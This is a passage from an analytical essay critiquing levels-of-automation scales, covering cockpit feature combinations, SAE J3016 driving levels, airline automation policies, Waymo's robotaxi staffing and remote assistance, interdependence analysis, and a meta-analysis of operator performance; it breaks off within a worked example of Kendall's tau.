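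The two qualities are also harder to separate than they appear on the chart. Some researchers define autonomy as a machine's ability to generate its own goals, which Bradshaw and colleagues treat as a form of self-sufficiency. But choosing its own goals seems at least as much a form of self-direction. Self-sufficiency also varies from task to task, so a rover might need one mark for driving and another for picking out interesting rocks. Bradshaw and colleagues allow for further dimensions, saying that autonomy has "at least" two.

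They advise designers to move diagonally up the chart, giving a machine more freedom as it becomes more capable. A machine that has more freedom and is more capable than another is more autonomous by anyone's definition. So even on this account some machines rank above others, and the difficulty is in comparing two machines when one has more freedom and the other is more capable.

### Seven objections of unequal strength

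Under the second myth, Bradshaw and colleagues give seven objections in addition to the board's reasons. Each gets only a few sentences, and some are much better than others.

The weakest objection is that levels are not "human-centered". The authors argue that if levels were, designers would not need constant reminders that technology should be usable, useful and understandable. But designers need the same reminders about ticket machines and tax forms, which are not graded for autonomy, so the need for reminders doesn't show that levels are at fault.

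Another objection is that levels encourage people to oversimplify, for instance by picturing simultaneous activities as a sequence. This may well be true, but the article supports it with research on how people simplify complicated subjects in general, which does not show that levels make them do it. Showing that would require comparing designers who use a scale with similar designers who don't, and the article cites no such comparison.

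A further complaint, that levels leave out teamwork, is fair, but meeting it is a lot to expect of a scale. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a paper from MIT's AgeLab, separates a "who does what" perspective, to which levels belong, from one about "how to work together". A level can show that a person must take over when the machine reaches its limits, but not whether the machine gives any sign that it is approaching them. Organisation charts have a similar gap, since they show who reports to whom but not how well people cooperate, and companies still find them useful. Bradshaw and colleagues also call the insufficiency of levels one of the board's most significant findings, but this adds little independent support because Woods contributed to both documents.

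The other complaint is that levels do not help designers turn research about people's work into software. In a 2018 commentary, Jamieson and Skraaning similarly doubt that models of levels match what operators do in complex systems. If these criticisms are right, designers need more than levels, but buyers and officials could still use levels as a description.

The objection about context is stronger. Bradshaw and colleagues say that nobody can automate a function well without understanding the task, the goals and the circumstances. A taxi company in a city with heavy snow learns very little from a bare "Level 4" if the maker designed the system for Arizona. J3016 allows for this by pairing the level with a design domain.

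The critics are also right that a single level can cover very different kinds of work and give operators very different degrees of control. At the level where the computer acts unless a person stops it, one system might discard radar signals that look like noise, and another might fire at an incoming missile. The missile system's operator sees a target and has a few seconds to object, but the radar system's operator may have no idea what it is about to discard, so the right to object gives them little control.

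The most damaging objection is that levels are not consistently ordinal, so a higher number does not always mean more autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues say that people often cannot tell which of two actions ranks higher on the autonomy scale, and they point to machines that are low in self-sufficiency but high in self-directedness. They do not work through an example, but an airliner's cockpit provides a simple one.

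### Eight ways to fly the same aircraft

An airliner has several automated features that pilots can switch on separately. The autopilot steers the aircraft. The autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director displays steering cues that the pilot can follow by hand. If each of these three can be on or off, there are eight combinations.

A cautious rule would rank one combination of automated functions above another only if the first includes every function in the second and at least one more. Autopilot with autothrottle then ranks above autopilot alone. But the rule cannot rank autopilot alone against autothrottle alone, because the first automates only the steering and the second automates only the engine power, leaving the other task to the pilot.

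Eight combinations make 28 pairs. The rule ranks 19 of them and leaves these nine unranked:

- three pairs that set one feature against another, such as autopilot against autothrottle;
- three pairs that set two features against a different two, such as autopilot and autothrottle against autopilot and flight director;
- three pairs that set one feature against the other two together, such as autopilot against autothrottle and flight director.

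The longest possible ladder has four rungs, starting with all three features off and adding one at a time. Any such ladder leaves out half of the eight combinations. There are six such ladders, one for each order of switching on the features, and nothing about the aircraft makes any one of them correct.

The problem grows quickly with more features. In a ranked pair, each feature is either off in both combinations, on in both, or on only in the higher one. With *n* features that gives 3ⁿ possibilities, but 2ⁿ of them compare a combination with itself, which leaves 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ ranked pairs. Three features give 27 − 8 = 19 ranked pairs.

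| Features | Combinations | Pairs | Pairs without a ranking | Rungs on the longest ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 55 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 496 | 285 | 6 |

With five features, more than half of the pairs have no ranking. Some aircraft may not allow every combination, which would reduce these numbers. But as long as a pilot can use each of two features without the other, at least one pair stays unranked.

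An airline could rank the settings by counting how many features are on. This puts flight director with autothrottle above autopilot alone, even though the pilot steers by hand in the first setting and the machine steers in the second. The airline could instead give the features different weights, so that the autopilot counts for more. This produces a complete ranking, but the weights depend on what the airline cares about. A manager who wants pilots to practise steering would weight the autopilot heavily, while one who worries about an unnoticed loss of speed might give the autothrottle the most weight, and they would rank the same eight settings differently.

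The driving levels contain a small version of this problem. A car can automate steering, speed control, both or neither, and nobody can rank steering alone against speed control alone. SAE International gives either one alone the same rank, Level 1, and has no separate level for a system that watches the road while a person steers.

In *Enough Fluff*, a paper on how people in aviation talk about automation, Kaliardos (2022) of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sees the same selection in J3016. He counts steering, speed control and responding to events as three functions, each with a normal and a fallback mode. Somebody also has to judge whether conditions suit each function, which brings the count to 12, and separating decisions from actions makes it 24. If each of the 24 could go to either a person or a machine, there would be more than 16 million ways to divide the work. Most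 would be absurd, but six levels still cover only a tiny fraction of them. Kaliardos finds no clear reason for choosing these six beyond a progression towards more automation. He grants that the result is simple and may be good enough for describing cars.

SAE International responds that its level numbers are names and do not rank anything. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, says in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* that SAE added this statement in the second edition of J3016, partly at his urging, but that he thought it was not enough. The statement answers the logical objection, since names do not need an order, but it means SAE can no longer claim that a Level 3 system is more autonomous than a Level 2 one.

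### Airlines that dropped rigid levels

Several airlines encountered the ordering problem in practice. In 2013 a joint working group of regulators, aircraft makers, airlines and pilots' representatives reported to the FAA on how crews use the systems that control an aircraft's path (*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*). The group found that airline policies varied widely. Some let pilots use whatever automation they thought appropriate, and others required the highest level possible in the circumstances.

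Several airlines began with strict definitions of levels in a simple hierarchy. After training pilots and flying with them, the airlines decided that the hierarchy did not exist. Pilots could independently select the autopilot, flight director, autothrottle and flight management system (the computer that holds the planned route), and they used these in combinations that did not fit the levels. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the right combination for the situation.

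Gawron (2019) writes in *Automation in Aviation* that some aircraft operators recognise only three levels: flying by hand, flying with the autopilot engaged and short-term guidance from the crew, and flying for hours with the autopilot and the flight management computer. This scale has no obvious place for the ordinary case of a pilot steering by hand while the autothrottle manages the engines.

The choice of scale matters most when something goes wrong. Some policies told confused pilots to drop to the lowest level of automation by switching everything off and flying manually until they had resolved the problem. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group warned that this might be too simple, because on some aircraft it could be better to disconnect the autopilot but leave the automatic control of engine power on. A pilot who thinks only in terms of higher and lower levels could easily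 overlook that option.

This is better evidence than anything in the seven myths article, because it comes from organisations that tried levels and changed their minds. It is still limited. The finding rests on interviews and some additional references, and the report doesn't name or count the airlines or compare their safety records before and after the change. Woods was also in this group, but as one of 34 members, who included people from Boeing, Airbus and several airlines. Kaliardos later wrote that "many" operators had needed to revise their policies, but the original says "several".

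The airlines were also using levels specifically to tell pilots what to do. In *Some Lessons Learned About Flight Deck Automated Systems*, Abbott (2015), who co-chaired the working group for the FAA, calls levels "a useful concept for communicating ideas about automated systems" but says they can be hard to put into operation. An instructor might reasonably talk about low and high levels of automation on the first day of a course and then teach the actual combinations.

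A year later, another FAA advisory committee, ACT ARC, proposed a different starting point for airline policy. Its *Recommendation 16-10* (2016) advises airlines to build their policies around the aircraft's path, for which the pilots always remain responsible, and to treat automated systems as some of the tools for managing it. The committee noted that some airlines had given crews a list of levels and left them to decide which to use and when. Under its proposal, the airline would explain, for each type of aircraft, what each tool is good for and when to combine them.

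### A continuum or several dimensions

Critics of levels often combine two objections. The Defense Science Board said that autonomy is a continuum, and Bradshaw and colleagues say that it has several dimensions. These claims are compatible, but one is a stronger objection to levels than the other.

If autonomy were a single continuum, levels would be a rough version of a real order. A speed limit, for example, divides a continuum in two. Drivers just above and just below the limit are going at almost the same speed, yet only the faster one gets a fine. That may be unfair at the margin, but everyone above the limit is still going faster than everyone below it. Voting ages and exam pass marks work the same way. The continuum objection is therefore a reason to draw lines carefully, and a threshold can be useful even when cases on either side of it differ only slightly.

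The boundaries between levels can be poorly drawn. Kaliardos examines three categories that the FAA proposed for air taxis and similar aircraft. In the first, a person always directly controls the systems. In the second, a person supervises and can take full control. In the third, a person monitors passively and acts when the automation prompts them. He finds that today's airliners fit more than one category. Pilots often engage automation and take over when necessary, which fits the second, but cockpit alerts also prompt them to act, which seems to fit the third. He cannot tell where active monitoring ends and passive monitoring begins. Clearer definitions would help.

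Adding finer levels would not help if automation has several dimensions, because then there is no single order to divide up. Gawron reports that in 1987 Earl Wiener described cockpit automation with two continuous scales, one for how much the computer controls and one for how much it monitors. An aircraft that the pilot flies by hand while the computer watches for high ground and other aircraft is high in monitoring and low in control, while an aircraft with a basic autopilot and no warning systems is the reverse. Dividing either scale more finely would not show which aircraft is more automated.

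The cockpit example also shows that the two objections are independent. Each of its three features is either on or off, yet nine pairs still have no ranking. Bradshaw and colleagues could therefore be right about the dimensions even if the board were wrong about the continuum.

The seven myths critique undermines the ranking of systems on a single scale, but it doesn't rule out categories. An airline's limits on the length, width and depth of cabin bags sort every bag into "allowed" or "not allowed" without ranking them all by size. Level 3 in J3016 is a category of this type. A manufacturer can say whether it designed a feature to fit the definition, a lawmaker can base duties on the answer, and neither has to believe that Level 3 marks a halfway point in some general quantity called autonomy.

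### Finer levels and what they leave out

Defenders of levels had an answer to part of this well before 2013. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave up the idea of one level for a whole system. Sheridan had also worked on the original ten levels. As Gawron explains, the model divides automation into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The ten levels now describe only the choosing stage.

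Rating each stage of automation separately shows differences that an average can hide. A heart monitor collects readings and checks them for danger by itself but leaves the treatment to a nurse, so it rates high in the first two stages and low in the others. A simple infusion pump delivers a dose that a nurse has chosen and set, so it rates high only in the last stage. An average might place the two machines close together, although a nurse has to do quite different things with each. With separate ratings, nobody has to say which machine is more automated.

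The model proposed by Parasuraman and colleagues answers much of the complaint that levels lump different kinds of work together. It also makes one of the charges against levels look unfair. Bradshaw and colleagues say that levels reinforce the substitution myth, but Parasuraman and colleagues warn in their summary that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They offer the model as a way to decide which functions to automate and how far, and they expect designers to judge each choice by its effects on people, including their workload and how well they keep their skills. A careless reader could still treat the levels as a ladder, but that would be a misuse of the model.

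Stages do not solve the cockpit problem, however. An autopilot and an autothrottle both carry out actions, so they belong to the same stage, and a single rating for that stage cannot show which of them is on. The ratings also have to distinguish functions, as Endsley's grid does in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. For each function, such as guidance, targeting or object recognition, a designer chooses a level from fully manual to fully autonomous and decides when it applies. An aircraft could guide itself throughout a flight while a person handles targeting. J3016 similarly grades features instead of cars.

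If an airline rated each cockpit feature separately, it could describe all eight combinations exactly by listing which features are on, but the aircraft as a whole would have no level. The other refinements also lose the single level. Rating five functions at each of four stages produces 20 ratings, or 60 if they can change between take-off, cruise and landing. The result is an autonomy profile whose entries are levels. Replacing the single number with a profile answers the objection about dimensions, but it loses the main attraction of a level, which is that people can say it in two words and remember it.

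Even a profile like this may be too coarse. David Kaber's article on the assumptions behind types and levels of automation opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, described in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Miller (2017) responds to Kaber in *The Risks of Discretization* that any set of levels divides a continuous space with many dimensions into blocks and treats everything inside a block as the same. His counterexample is an automated e-mail filter. He says that a single level misrepresents what the filter does and how it deals with its users, and that giving each stage of each component its own level doesn't fix this.

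Suppose an email filter silently deletes messages that carry a known virus, moves probable junk to a folder where the user can find it, and leaves doubtful messages in the inbox with a warning. All three are decisions about what to do with a message, so they belong to the same stage. On Sheridan's list, however, the deletion would be close to the top and the warning close to the bottom. If the filter also learns from the messages a user rescues from the junk folder, its treatment of a particular sender can change from one week to the next. Any single level assigned to that stage would be wrong for much of the mail.

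Miller's point applies to any set of categories, including levels. "Mammal" covers both bats and whales, and zoologists keep the word because mammals have enough in common for many purposes. How much a level can safely leave out depends on who uses it. Someone deciding whether to look in the junk folder needs to know only that the filter sometimes moves mail without asking. An engineer trying to find out why an invoice disappeared needs the exact rule that the filter applied to that message, which no level includes.

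## Whether levels imply steady progress toward removing people

People can also read a numbered scale as a forecast. Someone who learns that driving has levels from 0 to 5 may conclude that cars are moving up one level at a time and will continue until nobody drives. In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) argue that the levels encourage this belief. They say the levels support three myths: that automation increases in a straight line, that it directly displaces human work, and that more of it is better. They also argue that the levels now benefit developers far more than the public. Both are social researchers who spent three years working with and interviewing the people who build self-driving cars.

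David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT, had argued against similar beliefs five years earlier in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). He describes a "myth of linear progress" in which technology moves from machines with people aboard, to machines that people operate from a distance, to machines that operate without people. He says that in practice the three kinds develop side by side and change one another.

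His opening example is the search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Autonomous underwater robots scanned the seabed with sonar while twelve engineers on a ship worked in twelve-hour shifts. Each time a robot surfaced, the engineers spent about 45 minutes downloading its data and another half hour processing it, then searched the images for anything that wasn't rock. After five days they saw a field of debris and reprogrammed the robots to photograph it. A different robot, which people steered through a cable, later brought up the flight recorders. The job still needed a remote-controlled robot as well as the autonomous ones, and both kinds depended on the people on the ship.

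The idea of steady progress combines four claims about higher levels: they are harder to build, they arrive later, they are better, and they progressively remove people. Some of these claims could be true without the others.

### Level 3 may be harder than Level 4

A level is a poor guide to difficulty unless the conditions are also known. Stayton and Stilgoe compare two Level 4 systems that had little else in common. Waymo's minivans drove on public roads in Arizona, while slow shuttles at Heathrow Airport had their own infrastructure and stayed away from the public.

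According to Stayton and Stilgoe, people in the field commonly describe it as a surprise that Level 3 might be harder to engineer than Level 4. The difficulty is the handover, because a Level 3 car's makers must find a way to regain the attention of someone who may have been reading. Goldberg, reviewing Mindell's book in *Nature*, recalls Google saying that the least reliable part of its self-driving cars was a person trying to take the wheel. Google therefore removed the steering wheel. Mindell agreed that the handover was hard, but he thinks removing the wheel was a mistake and that the essential work is to design controls and displays that keep people involved.

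Level 3 and Level 4 are most fairly compared under the same conditions, such as on the same stretch of motorway. The Level 4 software has to do all the driving that the Level 3 software does, and it also has to reach a safe stop on its own when something goes wrong. The Level 3 software can leave the worst cases to a person, but it has to recognise them early enough, get the person's attention and do something sensible if the person doesn't respond. SAE International's example of such a response is a car that stops in its lane and turns on its hazard lights, which is itself dangerous on a motorway. Level 4 therefore demands more of the machine but less of the machine and person together, and which level is harder overall depends on the road and on how well people take over.

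Level 5 is harder than Level 4 by definition, because it removes the limited design domain. John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, told technology conferences in 2017 that fully self-driving cars had arrived. A year later he said he was not sure anyone would ever reach Level 5, because "autonomy I think is always going to have some constraint on it".

Stayton and Stilgoe go further and call a category for unconditional systems "nonsensical". That is too strong, because J3016 allows a Level 5 car some limits. For example, a car that could drive on every road in the United States would still qualify if laws or business reasons kept it out of Canada and Mexico. Krafcik's doubt is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the levels as a timetable, since the last stage may never come.

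### The order in which systems arrived

Driverless transport is older than the driving levels. London's Victoria Line has run automatically since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers since it opened in 1987. Waymo's taxi service began in the Phoenix area in 2018, three years before Honda sold the first Level 3 car. Cars sold to private buyers have followed the order of the levels more closely, since Level 2 features were on sale well before Honda's car.

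Some projects have moved down the scale. *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015), an article about Mindell's book, describes the early expectation that computers would fly the Apollo missions to the Moon with the astronauts as passengers. Instead, the astronauts handled many critical functions, including the landings, and better software gave them more control. Engineers also expected undersea vehicles to progress toward working entirely alone, but as communications improved, vehicles that had even a little contact with people turned out to be more effective.

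Dating the arrival of Level 4 also requires deciding whether prototypes count. Companies often test "Level 4" vehicles with a safety driver at the wheel. SAE's standard, J3016, classifies a vehicle by the intended product, so a test driver does not lower the level. Stayton and Stilgoe are therefore wrong that such a vehicle can be no higher than Level 3 under SAE's own definitions, but they are right that the label can mislead the public. A company can truthfully say that it is testing a Level 4 car even though a person still has to watch the road at every moment, much as the driver of a Level 2 car does.

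This confusion still occurs. In September 2026 a woman photographed a Waymo car that seemed to have nobody in the driver's seat in Philadelphia, where the company was not allowed to run driverless cars. PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year* (2026) reports that the state transport department told Waymo to investigate. The company reviewed about two dozen drives near the spot and said that every car had a driver. A spokesman suggested that window tint, lighting and the expectation that the cars would one day be driverless could explain the picture. At the time Waymo was carrying passengers without drivers in about 15 other cities. Under J3016, its cars could be Level 4 both in those cities and in Philadelphia.

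Much of the progress in robotaxis has happened within Level 4. When Waymo expands from one city to 15, it becomes far more useful without changing level. Progress can also reverse while the cars remain at Level 4. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the company's cars from freeways after several entered active construction zones, and that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

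### Higher is sometimes better

J3016 says that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2. Mindell agrees that the highest level on a scale need not be the best. He says Apollo's digital computer made possible a *less* automated spacecraft, closer to what he calls "the perfect 5" on Sheridan's scale from 1 to 10. His point depends on the scale having an order.

A middle level of autonomy may also stop being the best one as machines improve. In Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics*, Mindell supports his view with chess, where he says the strongest players are often a human and a machine together. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

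A higher level of driving automation is clearly better for some people. A Level 3 car gives a blind person no independence because it needs someone who can take over. J3016 notes that only a Level 5 vehicle could meet non-drivers' travel needs as fully as an ordinary car meets drivers' needs. But the same vehicle might have no extra value for someone who enjoys driving on country roads. Stayton and Stilgoe want public debate to ask where these vehicles will be useful, whom they will benefit, and who will pay for them, none of which can be determined from a vehicle's level.

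Safety is easier to measure. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, described a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group. The study found that Waymo's vehicles were in 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The comparison included people who were driving very badly, and many safety experts think robotaxis should have to be safer than careful or professional drivers.

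This is good evidence that one Level 4 service is safer than the average human driver. It doesn't show that Level 4 is safer than Level 2 or Level 3, because the study did not compare them. The study also left out other companies' Level 4 cars, because only Waymo had published the necessary data. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* explains why a few good rides cannot replace that data. Human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so even a system much worse than a person would usually complete a short trip without trouble. Waymo had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of July 2026, which is enough for a proper comparison.

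### Where the taxi driver's work went

The claim that people disappear as levels rise depends on the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. The Defense Science Board also warned against this belief. David Woods developed the criticism of it in 2002, in one paper with Klaus Christoffersen and another with Sidney Dekker. They argued that a new machine changes the work around it and gives people tasks that did not exist before. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) make the same point about military equipment in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*. When automation takes over, they write, its operators have "new things to do", such as monitoring the machine and coordinating with it.

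Besides driving, a taxi driver, for example, finds a way round a blocked street, talks to the police after a collision, answers passengers' questions and cleans the back seat when someone is sick. If a company replaces the driver with software, it still needs a remote assistant for the blocked street, an emergency team for the collision, a customer-service agent for the questions and a depot worker for the seat. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker about the cleaning, which includes removing human faeces.

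*Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research by Leah Kaplan and colleagues at George Washington University, who studied the taxi service as a whole. They found that companies spread some of the driver's tasks over several jobs, combine others into a new or larger job, and create further jobs to support the automated system. The cars also need technicians for sensors that an ordinary taxi doesn't have.

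The work moved, but there may also be less of it. In an earlier study, Kaplan and other colleagues used observations, company and regulatory documents and interviews with 27 experts to model the staff a robotaxi service would need. They estimated that replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 per cent. The estimate depends on how many cars each worker can support, and nobody has yet counted the jobs across the industry. If the estimate is even roughly right, most drivers' jobs would disappear, even though critics are right that the driver's work did not vanish.

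### How many people watch the robotaxis

The most recent staffing figures come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026). The company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. The number of employees must be larger, because keeping one position filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours. Seventy positions would need about 294 people, or roughly one for every ten vehicles, before allowing for holidays and illness.

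Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines. According to Waymo, they don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request when its software can't determine what to do, an assistant gives advice, and the software can accept or reject it. The main exception is a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team can move a stopped vehicle.

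Waymo's figures make it very unlikely that people in distant offices are driving its cars, which is what sceptics suspect. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the assistants never paused between requests, they could spend at most 106 seconds on each ride. The cars also cover more than four million miles a week, which leaves less than 11 seconds of an assistant's time per mile, too little to drive a taxi. These are the company's own figures, however, and an assistant can affect a ride a great deal in a few seconds.

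*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites federal investigators who found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey had written to seven companies. All of them used remote staff, but none would disclose how often those staff step in. Tesla said that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Markey is a critic of the industry, but his findings rest largely on the companies' own answers. Without knowing how often staff step in, we can't tell whether having one assistant for 43 cars means that the cars rarely need help or that passengers sometimes wait for it.

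### Roles that people have left

Some railways have removed staff from roles they once filled on every train. The Docklands trains have no drivers, though staff still travel on them, and Copenhagen's metro routinely runs trains with no staff aboard. Railways have their own scale for this, with four grades of automation. Stayton and Stilgoe acknowledge that such scales have worked better where operators can control the surroundings. A metro operator can keep cyclists and delivery vans off the track, so very simple automation is enough.

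Robotaxis are a harder test because they share the streets with everybody else, and they count against part of Mindell's argument. He concluded from decades of examples that people add more human approvals and interventions as robots come closer to places where lives are at stake. Waymo did the opposite in Atlanta and Dallas, where it tested its cars with safety drivers for 14 or 15 months and then removed the drivers. In 2015 Mindell also predicted that Google's fully driverless approach, which became Waymo, would not be the most successful one. He may still be right if success means the number of cars on the road, because systems that help a driver are far more common, but his prediction has turned out poorly for taxis.

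His examples may have misled him because they came from the deep sea, space and aviation. Employing a dozen engineers is a small part of the cost of finding an airliner on the ocean floor, so there was little reason to remove them. In a conventional taxi, the driver can account for more than half of the cost, according to International Energy Agency figures that Salvador cites. A taxi company that can operate without drivers has a strong reason to do so, whatever scale engineers use to describe its cars.

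Mindell could reply that robotaxis still depend on people. He says that every apparently autonomous system has a "wrapper of human control", and that "Only a rock is truly autonomous". But he counts the programmers who wrote the software years earlier as part of that wrapper. By this definition no machine could be free of people, so the claim can't distinguish a taxi with a driver from one without. It is more useful to ask, as he also does, where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when. For a Waymo ride, they are assistants and cleaners rather than drivers, and they work only when a car sends a request for help or returns to the depot. Some are in offices in Arizona and the Manila time zone rather than in the car.

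### Whether readers take the numbers as ranks

SAE International defends its levels by saying that it never meant the numbers to suggest progress. The 2018 edition of J3016 calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal" and says that they imply no order of merit, sophistication or deployment. The 2021 edition repeats this, but its list of what SAE added to the earlier German levels includes distinctions that "provide for a step-wise progression through the levels", which seems to imply an order.

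Stayton and Stilgoe say that the nominal reading does not match people's intuitions about numbered categories. This is plausible, but they don't test it. The survey evidence they cite is about whether consumers know if they can already buy a self-driving car. Advertising could confuse people about that even if they had never heard of the levels. No one seems to have tested directly whether readers treat the driving levels as ranks.

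Such an experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give everyone the same descriptions of two systems, labelling them "Level 3" and "Level 4" for half of the participants and "conditional driving automation" and "high driving automation" for the rest. They would then ask which system is safer, newer and harder to build. If the numbered group chose the Level 4 system more often than the other group chose the same system, the numbers would be responsible. A third group with neutral labels would also help, since "high" suggests a ranking too.

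The evidence so far is indirect. Carmakers advertise "Level 2-Plus" and "L2.9", which would be pointless if buyers saw the numbers only as names. PAVE's *Safe Autonomy* also describes significant public confusion and misuse of the levels, and warns that a higher level is not necessarily safer. It attributes these problems more to the levels' engineering viewpoint than to their numbering, and proposes simpler categories based on how drivers and organisations use the vehicles.

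### Describing the conditions

Stayton and Stilgoe want developers to drop numbered levels and say much more about the conditions in which a system works. Developers would describe the place, the type of road, the infrastructure, the road rules and how other people there behave. They would also state whether they are testing the system or offering it to the public. Waymo's descriptions for Philadelphia and San Francisco would then differ, because its cars in Philadelphia have a specialist behind the wheel while passengers in San Francisco ride alone. The San Francisco description would also have changed when California closed its freeways to the cars, even though the level stayed the same.

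Stayton and Stilgoe also hope to change what engineers build. They argue that the levels direct attention towards more sensors and computing power in the car, and away from connected vehicles, detailed maps and better roads. A traffic light that signals to approaching cars when it will change could make automated driving work better, but it would not raise any car's level. This argument resembles the Defense Science Board's complaint about displays for commanders, and it has the same weakness, because they don't show that anyone spent less on traffic lights because of J3016. Maps are a poor example, because Dizikes lists a need for perfectly updated maps among the challenges of Google's cars in 2015, so the company most determined to remove the driver could hardly ignore maps.

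Much of what Stayton and Stilgoe ask for would fit into J3016's operational design domain, which already covers place, weather and type of road. The standard requires a limited feature to have one but leaves its contents to the manufacturer. A fuller, public version would be an improvement, and people could use it with or without a level. Stayton and Stilgoe even recommend another set of levels, a European project's Infrastructure Support levels for Automated Driving, which classifies roads by how well they support automated driving.

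### Designing for interdependence

Conditions describe where a machine works, but a designer also has to decide how it will work with people. For this, Stayton and Stilgoe point to Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who start from interdependence, the ways in which people and machines rely on each other during a task. Johnson works at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, as did three of the four authors of the seven myths article. His team's method, interdependence analysis, goes roughly as follows:

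1. Break the job into small tasks, and list what each one requires someone to perceive, decide or do.
2. For each requirement, rate how well each possible performer could meet it alone: fully, fully but not reliably, only with help, or not at all.
3. Rate what the other members of the team could add. Their help might be essential, or it might only make the work faster or more reliable.
4. Work out what the partners need in order to help each other. Each may have to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, or redirect it.
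5. Build those things into the machine and its controls, test them, and revise the ratings.

Suppose a robot has to turn a valve in a damaged factory while its operator sits in another building. With invented ratings, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Requirement | Robot alone | What the operator can add | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the valve | Can do it, but not reliably | Recognises it at a glance | A view from the robot's sensors, and a way to mark the valve |
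| Choose a grip | Needs help with unfamiliar shapes | Judges whether the grip will hold | A preview of the grip that the operator can adjust |
| Turn the valve | Can do it reliably | Notices if the hand slips | A live display of the hand, and a stop command |

A designer working from Sheridan's list might ask whether the robot should wait for the operator's approval or act unless the operator objects. The table shows that either choice would fail without a preview, because the operator would have nothing to judge. It also shows that the robot and operator can share a task in more than one way. If the robot finds the valve, the operator only has to confirm it. Otherwise, the operator can mark the valve and let the robot continue.

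Johnson's institute used this approach in the Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response robot contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its team won the simulation round in June 2013 and came second in the trials that December. It came second again in the June 2015 finals, where its robot completed all eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door and turning a valve. Several teams in the finals used the same model of robot, Atlas, and the institute's team placed highest among them.

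Three strong results in a row show that engineers can build a competitive system using interdependence analysis, but not how much of the success came from the analysis, because the teams also differed in their walking software, operators and luck. The South Korean team that won the finals had a different robot, which could kneel and roll on wheels. This was a great advantage because many robots in the contest fell over. A better test would give several teams the same robot and software and have only some use interdependence analysis to design the controls.

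## Whether a level predicts how operators perform

An engineer choosing between two control room designs would like to know how operators will cope with each one before anyone builds it. One design might recommend an action and wait for approval, while the other acts unless the operator stops it. If each level of automation had a known effect on people, the engineer could look up both levels in a table to see how hard operators would have to work, how well they would follow what was happening, and how well they would perform after the automation failed.

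Researchers saw the need for such data as early as 1951, when Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared what people and machines do well. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) argue that most of the data are still missing. They quote Price, who wrote in 1985 that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will".

Unlike the definitions in J3016, a table that predicts how operators will perform can be wrong, and experiments can show it.

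### Ranking eighteen experiments

The best-known attempt to fill in the table is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. Linda Onnasch, a psychologist then at the Technical University of Berlin, published it in 2014 with three colleagues, including Christopher Wickens, who had helped devise the model that gives each stage of a task its own level. They collected 18 experiments carried out since 1990, each of which had tested people with at least two amounts of automation.

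To compare the experiments, Onnasch's team ranked the systems within each one by *degree of automation*, with manual work at rank 0. A system ranked higher if it had a higher level at the same stage or took over a later stage. For example, hospital software that recommends a treatment has a higher degree of automation than software that only makes a diagnosis.

This rule leaves some pairs of systems unranked, as with an airliner's autopilot and autothrottle. If one system makes the whole diagnosis by itself and another only suggests a few treatments to a doctor, the diagnosis system has the higher level but the treatment system works at the later stage. This problem did not arise in the meta-analysis because none of the 18 experiments compared such a pair, so its results don't help a designer who must choose between two such systems.

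The team then ranked the results in each experiment and measured how closely the two rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. It works by comparing every possible pair of conditions. Suppose an experiment produced these invented scores, where higher is better:

| Condition | Rank | Score while the automation works | Score after it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 | 60 | 60 |
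| Low automation | 1 | 70 | 55 |
| Medium automation | 2 | 85 | 45 |
| High automation | 3 | 80 | 50 |

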